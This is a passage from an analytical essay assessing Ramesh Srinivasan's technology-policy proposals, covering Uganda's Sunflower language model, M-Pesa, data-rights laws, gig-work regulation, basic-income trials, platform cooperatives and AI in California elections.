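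The larger model translated better than its rivals in 24 of the 31 Ugandan languages tested. Scored from 0 to 1 on how closely its characters matched a professional translation, it averaged 0.44 when translating into English, compared with 0.41 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.35 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. When translating from English, it led Gemini by more, 0.36 to 0.30, although Gemini did slightly better on a measure based on whole words. Both companies have since released much stronger models, so Sunflower may have lost some of its lead.

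Even then, the larger Sunflower model was well behind GPT-4o on general knowledge. It got 42 per cent right in a multiple-choice test in Luganda, Swahili and Kinyarwanda, compared with 65 per cent for GPT-4o. Volunteers also found that it invented facts and sometimes answered in the wrong language. These faults are serious because people might ask the model about medical problems such as a child's fever.

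Before Sunbird's training, Qwen 3 was very weak in these languages. The 32B model scored 0.19 for translation, averaged over both directions, and the training raised this to 0.40. The main stage took about eight hours on eight specialised chips, which would cost a few hundred dollars to rent. Collecting the texts and paying translators surely cost more. Alibaba had already paid for the far more expensive work of training Qwen 3 from scratch.

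Sunbird therefore controls much of how Sunflower is made and used. It chose the languages and the texts, and Alibaba cannot switch off or alter a copy of Qwen 3 that Sunbird has downloaded, whereas OpenAI can withdraw a model from its customers. But Sunbird cannot inspect everything Alibaba used to train Qwen 3, and Alibaba has no obligation to release Qwen 3's successors. Sunflower may also have inherited Qwen's tendency to avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors, which translation tests would not detect. For many uses, such as translating farming advice, this hardly matters, but it is more serious if schools or newsrooms rely on the model.

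Cheaper computing in Uganda is a more realistic aim than building a model from scratch, which would remove this dependence but cost far more and probably produce a worse model. In March 2026 Makerere and Uganda's research network opened a National AI Research Cloud, which offers researchers computing power and storage. RENU (2026), the network's operator, says the money came from a secretariat under the president's office. The Hewlett Foundation and IDRC funded Sunflower, so the Ugandan model used American and Canadian money as well as Chinese software.

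### M-Pesa

Srinivasan says that few of Makerere's researchers start companies because the Ugandan government gives them almost no support and Kampala attracts much less foreign investment than Nairobi, Kenya's capital. He told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that "the constraints people face actually force a type of innovation". Kenya's mobile money service, M-Pesa, is a good example. When the phone company Safaricom launched it in March 2007, most Kenyans had no bank account, but millions had a mobile phone.

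A customer registers with Safaricom and hands cash to an agent, often a small shopkeeper, who transfers the same amount of electronic money to the customer's account. To send money, the customer enters the recipient's number, the amount and a PIN in a menu on the phone. Both people get a text message confirming the transfer, and the recipient can exchange the money for cash at another agent. This works without a smartphone or an internet connection. Safaricom keeps the customers' cash in trust at commercial banks. Its fees take a larger share of small transfers than of large ones.

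M-Pesa is an awkward example of grassroots technology. The British company Vodafone, a major shareholder in Safaricom, developed it with nearly £1 million of British aid. For years the Kenyan state owned 35 per cent of Safaricom, while Vodafone and its South African subsidiary Vodacom owned 40 per cent. In December 2025 Vodacom agreed to raise its stake to 55 per cent by buying shares from the state and Vodafone. M-Pesa brought Safaricom about 161 billion Kenyan shillings ($1.2 billion) in the year to March 2025. Its customers have no vote on the fees, unlike the villages in TIC, which own their local networks.

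Ordinary people, however, supplied much of the invention behind M-Pesa without getting a share of the business. By 2002, people in Uganda, Botswana and Ghana were sending one another prepaid phone credit as a kind of money. Vodafone first designed M-Pesa for repaying small loans, and changed its plans after people in the Kenyan pilot used it to send money to each other.

The best-known evidence that M-Pesa helped the poor is *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (2016), by the economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack. They followed about 1,600 Kenyan households between 2008 and 2014, and compared places where the number of agents grew quickly in the early years with places where it grew slowly. They estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, 2 per cent of Kenya's total, out of extreme poverty, and that 185,000 women had moved into business or retail as their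 main work. The gains were largest in households headed by women.

Two per cent of 1,600 households is only 32, so the national figure depends on a fairly small difference. Suri and Jack also assume that the number of agents did not grow fastest in places that were going to get richer anyway. They checked for this, but the agents were not randomly assigned.

In *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?*, Milford Bateman, Maren Duvendack and Nicholas Loubere (2019) criticised the study for ignoring businesses that failed or lost customers to the new ones, the debts that digital lending encourages, and the profits that leave Kenya for foreign shareholders. The first point is weaker than it sounds, because Suri and Jack measured the spending of households near agents whether or not those households used M-Pesa, so a trader's losses to a neighbour should have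 lowered their estimate. The point about profits is a fair complaint about who owns M-Pesa, but households can escape poverty even if Vodafone's shareholders also profit.

The worry about debt is more serious. M-Shwari, a loan service that Safaricom and a Kenyan bank launched in 2012, charged 7.5 per cent for a 30-day loan, or 90 per cent a year before compounding. Even so, *Fintech and household resilience to shocks* (Suri, Jack and Prashant Bharadwaj, 2021) found that access to these loans made families 6.3 percentage points less likely to forgo an expense after a setback such as an illness. The study compared people just above and just below the credit score needed for a loan, so the result may not hold for the poorest people, who were further from qualifying.

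A randomised trial in Bangladesh supports the case for mobile money itself. For *Poverty and Migration in the Digital Age* (2021), Jean Lee, Jonathan Morduch and colleagues taught rural families and their relatives working in the city to use a similar service. After a year, the relatives who used it had increased the money they sent home by 26 per cent of the original average, and the families were spending 7.5 per cent more. The city workers were also less poor, but they reported worse health.

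## Proposals on data rights, work and ownership

In an interview with Jacobi (2020), *Telling a Different Story about Technology, with Ramesh Srinivasan*, Srinivasan said that community networks "might not supplant the scale-based dominance of Facebook or Amazon". He therefore also wants new laws and institutions. In the introduction to *Beyond the Valley*, he lists privacy-protecting systems, universal basic income, portable benefits, union organising, digital cooperatives and worker councils, which let employees take part in running a company. He also asks governments and technology companies to answer to users, and engineers to include more people in design.

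The introduction offers these as examples to learn from, which helps explain Schneider's complaint that the book lacks sophisticated proposals. Srinivasan gave more detail in a June 2020 CNN article, in which he and Rene Bermudez proposed a Digital Bill of Rights. According to UCLA, it would make companies disclose what data they collect and let the public audit their algorithms, and it also calls for antitrust investigations and payments to people for their data.

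Srinivasan wrote the next version of his proposals with Dipayan Ghosh, who had advised both Facebook and the Obama White House. *A new social contract for technology* (Srinivasan and Ghosh, 2022) calls for principles that both companies and states must follow, though these would not be binding until a legislature turned them into law. It also supports payment for data, basic income and digital cooperatives, and proposes regulating the largest companies somewhat like utilities.

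### Rights over data

A year before the book came out, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman whom Srinivasan informally advises and whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, drafted something closer to a law. Khanna (2018) set out ten principles in *Facebook's and Google's Breaches Show It's Time for an Internet Bill of Rights*, written with help from consumer groups and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. People could see the data a company holds on them, correct it and move it to another service. Companies would need consent to collect data and could take no more than the service requires. They would have to protect it and report breaches promptly, and could not use it to discriminate. Two principles concern access to the internet itself, including net neutrality, which stops internet providers from blocking or slowing services they dislike.

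Congress has not turned the list into a general privacy law. It came closest in July 2022, when a House committee approved a bill 53 to 2, but the full House never voted on it, partly because Californians feared it would override their own stronger rules. The federal regulator restored net neutrality rules in 2024, but an appeals court struck them down in January 2025.

The states have done much more. About 20 have general privacy laws, and most of these let people see, correct and delete their data. Unlike Khanna's principles, they usually let a company collect ordinary data without consent until someone objects. Maryland's law is closer to his principles because it limits collection to what a requested service reasonably needs. A 2025 Utah law, due to take effect in July 2026, requires social networks to let users take their connections to a rival. That could help people leave Facebook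 without losing touch with their friends, but only if the two networks exchange messages.

California has also acted against data brokers, companies that buy and sell personal information, as Srinivasan urged in the interview that PBS SoCal covered. Californians used to have to find each broker and ask it separately to delete their data, which hardly anyone would do. Since January 2026, they have been able to send a single deletion request to all of the more than 500 brokers registered in the state. Brokers had to start processing these requests in August.

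Tisné (2018), in *It's time for a bill of data rights*, calls data ownership "flawed" and "counterproductive", because an organisation can use other people's data to draw conclusions about you, however much control you have over your own. For example, a lender that knows only your age, postcode and job can use the repayment records of thousands of similar people to estimate whether you will repay, even if you refuse to share your own records. Tisné would instead give people rights against surveillance, hidden manipulation and discrimination, whoever the data came from.

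This objection counts against some of Srinivasan's proposals more than others. He and Bermudez wrote of people's data that "they are ours and no one else's", but a message has a sender and a recipient, and a genetic test also reveals something about the customer's brothers and sisters. Payments for data would also be small. Meta made a profit of about $62 billion in 2024 and had about 3.35 billion daily users, so sharing out the whole profit would have given each of them less than $19 for the year. American users bring in several times the average, so their share could be larger, but it would still do little about inequality.

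Public auditing is a stronger proposal because an auditor can test whether a system treats people fairly without settling who owns its data, much as the ACLU tested Amazon's face-recognition software from outside the company. Auditors would still need access to systems that companies keep private and a regulator willing to act on what they find.

Srinivasan has got much of the antitrust action he asked for, with mixed results. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, but declined the next year to make it sell its Chrome browser. Another judge ruled in November 2025 that the government had failed to prove Meta was a monopoly. The government also sued Amazon in 2023, mostly over its treatment of the merchants who sell on its site, not over the link between its cloud computing and retail businesses that had worried Srinivasan.

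### Gig work

In the introduction, Srinivasan blames the gig economy, in which people find work one job at a time through an app, for making wages and benefits less secure. Much of this insecurity comes from workers' legal status. Independent contractors in the United States lack an employee's right to the minimum wage and unemployment insurance, and no employer pays part of their Social Security tax.

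Portable benefits are meant to give contractors some of the protection that employees have. Each company pays into a worker's account in proportion to the work done for it, and the worker keeps the account when moving between companies. In a Pennsylvania pilot that began in 2024, the delivery company DoorDash contributed 4 per cent of couriers' earnings before tips, or $800 for a courier who earned $20,000.

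But a company may offer portable benefits to avoid the greater expense of employing its workers. If DoorDash employed the same courier, its share of Social Security and Medicare taxes would be $1,530, before any sick pay or insurance. Portable benefits are clearly good for someone who works for many clients, but they are a worse deal for a driver who works full time for one app and might otherwise win the rights of an employee.

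A California law that took effect in 2020 treated workers as employees unless the company could show, among other things, that their work fell outside its usual business, which Uber would have struggled to show for its drivers. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other companies spent more than $200 million on Proposition 22, a ballot measure to exempt their drivers, and it passed that November with about 59 per cent of the vote.

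Proposition 22 keeps drivers as contractors but guarantees them 120 per cent of the local minimum wage, plus a payment per mile. The guarantee covers only the time between accepting a job and finishing it. A driver who spends a third of a shift waiting for jobs is therefore guaranteed only 80 per cent of the minimum wage, averaged over the whole shift. The payment per mile started at 30 cents, when the federal tax authority put the cost of running a car for business at 57.5 cents a mile.

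Drivers can also get help with health insurance, but only if they average at least 15 hours of such time a week with a single company, which makes it nearly the opposite of a portable benefit. Someone who drives 14 hours for Uber and 14 for Lyft gets nothing, while someone who drives 25 hours for one of them gets the full amount.

California's Supreme Court upheld Proposition 22 in July 2024, but in October 2025 the state gave ride-hailing drivers the right to unionise and bargain with the companies while remaining contractors. In return, the companies got lower insurance requirements. Of the ideas on Srinivasan's list, union organising has perhaps gained the most from this dispute, although the new law does not cover food delivery workers.

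The European Union chose a different approach in its 2024 platform work directive. If the facts suggest that an app controls how someone works, the law presumes that the person is an employee, and the company has to prove otherwise. This helps because a single driver rarely has the money or records to prove a case against Uber. The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. They can decide which facts count as control, so a courier's rights could still depend heavily on the country.

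Companies answer that if workers became employees, they would lose their flexibility and, in some cases, their jobs. Spain's experience partly supports this. After the country required delivery companies to employ their couriers in 2021, Deliveroo left. But its larger rival Glovo stayed, resisted the law for years, and announced in December 2024 that it would hire its couriers as employees.

### Basic income

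Universal basic income does not depend on having an employer, so it appeals to people who expect automation to destroy jobs. Srinivasan told Jacobi that the pandemic had shown more clearly than ever why people need it. The obvious objections are that it would cost too much and that people would work less.

OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, ran one of the largest American trials of basic income. It gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years between 2020 and 2023, and gave a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. A lottery decided who got the larger sum. All the participants were between 21 and 40, had low or modest household incomes and lived in Texas or Illinois.

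*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), by Eva Vivalt and colleagues, found that people who got the larger payment worked one to two hours less a week than the control group, and that their partners cut back by a similar amount. Their own annual income, excluding the payments, was $1,500 lower in the first version of the paper and about $2,000 lower in a later one. They used most of the extra time for leisure and did not find better jobs. Related research on the same people found that they felt less stressed in the first year, but the improvement did not last.

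The fall in work is real but modest. The payments were worth $11,400 a year more than the control group's, so a typical recipient was still more than $9,000 better off, before counting the partner's lost earnings. The results should disappoint anyone who hoped the money would lead to better careers or lasting good health, though there is less reason for disappointment if the main aim was to give poor people more money and a little more time.

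The trial cannot settle the question of cost. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, nearly half of what the federal government spends. Taxes could recover much of this from people who don't need it, but those taxes might also change how much people work, and nobody in the trial had to pay them. The trial also did not test what people do when automation has removed the jobs they would have gone back to.

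In July 2025, Srinivasan told a panel in Sacramento, recorded for Capitol Weekly's *Special Episode* (2025), that he considered a "universal basic dividend" more progressive than a basic income. Such a dividend is usually a share of the earnings from something the public owns. Alaska pays one from a fund built on oil revenue, and residents got about $1,700 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The idea fits Srinivasan's argument that taxpayers funded the early internet and deserve a return. He might also prefer it because people receive a dividend as owners and not as a favour. But Alaska's dividend is too small to live on, and the American public does not own a stake in most technology companies that could pay for a larger one.

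### Platforms owned by their workers

A platform cooperative would give workers a direct stake. Its members own the app, elect its board with one vote each, and share any surplus according to how much they have worked or sold. TIC's villages share their networks similarly, but a platform cooperative's members can live thousands of miles apart.

Stocksy, a Canadian cooperative that sells stock photographs, is one of the best-known successes. Bruce Livingstone and Brianna Wettlaufer started it, and it opened in 2013. Livingstone had sold an earlier photo agency to Getty Images for $50 million. Photographers join by buying a share for a dollar. They receive half the price of a standard licence and three-quarters of an extended one.

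In 2015 Stocksy sold $7.9 million in licences and paid its members a dividend of about $200,000. It had roughly 900 photographers, so the average dividend was a little over $200. Its higher royalties probably mattered more. Livingstone's former agency paid its exclusive photographers between 25 and 45 per cent, and at those rates Stocksy's members would have earned about $400,000 to $2 million less on the same sales. Members gained from ownership mainly because nobody was trying to push their royalties down.

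Stocksy was still in business in 2025 but has stayed small. That January, Getty Images and its rival Shutterstock, which together had revenue of about $2 billion a year, agreed to merge. Stocksy rejects most photographers who apply, which keeps its quality and prices high but means it cannot help most people in the trade. Software that generates images from written descriptions now threatens all of these businesses.

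The way it was funded shows why there are so few others like it. The founders lent the cooperative about $1 million, which they had because Livingstone had already sold a conventional company. Ordinary start-ups go to venture capitalists, who accept that most of their investments will fail because a few will make enormous profits. A cooperative cannot offer them such profits because there is usually no sale or stock market listing at which to cash in, and they cannot buy control because each member has one vote. Banks want collateral, which a new app doesn't have, and members often joined because they had little money.

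These obstacles matter most in businesses that have to be big before they are useful. A buyer can choose from Stocksy's photographs wherever the photographer lives, but a taxi app is useful only if there is a car nearby. Uber lost $8.5 billion in 2019, partly on discounts and incentives to attract riders and drivers. The Drivers Cooperative, which started in New York in 2021, took a 15 per cent commission, well below what Uber often keeps. It raised money from small investors online but could not come close to matching Uber's spending. It turned to arranged trips, such as journeys to medical appointments, which an agency pays for and which do not require a driver to be nearby.

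Srinivasan recognises part of this problem. He told the Sacramento panel that venture capitalists increasingly look for companies that could become near-monopolies, and neglect small and medium-sized businesses that could employ more people. He encouraged "cooperative thinking and municipal thinking" instead. Public loans would be a more specific answer. A city can value steady work for its drivers even if their app never makes large profits. Cities could also hire cooperatives to provide services they already pay for. Either approach would put public money at risk, and Red Hook's network shows the danger of relying on a grant that can run out.

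### From data to artificial intelligence

Srinivasan has applied these proposals to AI with few changes. In February 2025 he told the BBC that companies train language models on "our personal data" and that people have "little to no transparency, except in the European Union", as UCLA reported. Since January 2026, California has also required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information.

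A summary does not let people find their own posts in the training data or remove them. Deleting posts is also harder than deleting records from an ordinary database, because the company still has a model that learned from them. Even if the company retrained the model without one person's posts, the result would be almost the same. Tisné's objection to individual ownership is therefore stronger for AI than it was for advertising.

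At the Sacramento panel, Srinivasan mentioned data unions, which could partly answer the objection. Members would bargain together over who may use their data and at what price, and they could withdraw all of it at once. Through a union, Reddit's users might have demanded a share when the site sold access to their posts. But a union would need a great many members, and a developer could often buy similar material elsewhere.

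Srinivasan also proposed that the people an algorithm affects should help to design and audit it. As a practical first step, he suggested using A/B tests, which technology companies constantly run to compare versions of a product on different users. Companies could use them to test protections for citizens and workers, and measure how much these reduce engagement. This is one of his best ideas, because it needs no new technology and would replace a vague argument about trade-offs with a number. But a company has little reason to publish a number that makes it look bad, so a regulator would probably have to require the tests.

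He was less well informed on other points. He asked the panel why companies were not already watermarking AI-generated images and videos, but in 2024 California had passed a law, due to take effect in 2026, that requires large providers to embed hidden labels in them. He also praised the Chinese company DeepSeek for developing a language model for $6 million, and compared this with the hundreds of billions planned for Stargate, an American project to build data centres. The $6 million covered only the computing for a single training run, not earlier experiments, salaries or chips, while Stargate's budget was for buildings and equipment to serve many models over several years.

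His influence on legislation is hard to trace. He told the panel that he was still working on policy with Khanna, and UCLA's profile, *Ramesh Srinivasan*, adds that he has worked with several state legislators, including in California, on AI rights and regulation. Neither he nor the university connects this work to a particular bill.

During the 2026 election campaign, Srinivasan returned to the book's worry about voters who see completely different worlds. UCLA's *California's billionaire tax battle heats up as paid influencers target voters* reports his warning that personalised feeds, AI and targeted messages make it harder for voters to agree on what an issue is about. *Artificial intelligence flourished in California election advertising* (Amos 2026) reports that campaigns across the country spent more than $137 million on computer-generated images of events. That was a little over 1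 per cent of the $10.8 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact had forecast for political advertising in the election cycle. But generated images are cheap, so spending may understate how many of them voters saw.

Srinivasan's main request after the vote was for more oversight of how companies collect personal data and use it to target voters, according to UCLA's *How AI is reshaping California election advertising*. This goes further than watermarks, which can identify an image as artificial but cannot explain why a campaign chose to show it to a particular voter. California's privacy law would not give voters that explanation either, because it applies to businesses and not to political campaigns. Residents can now make data brokers delete their profiles, but campaigns can still start from the state's voter rolls.
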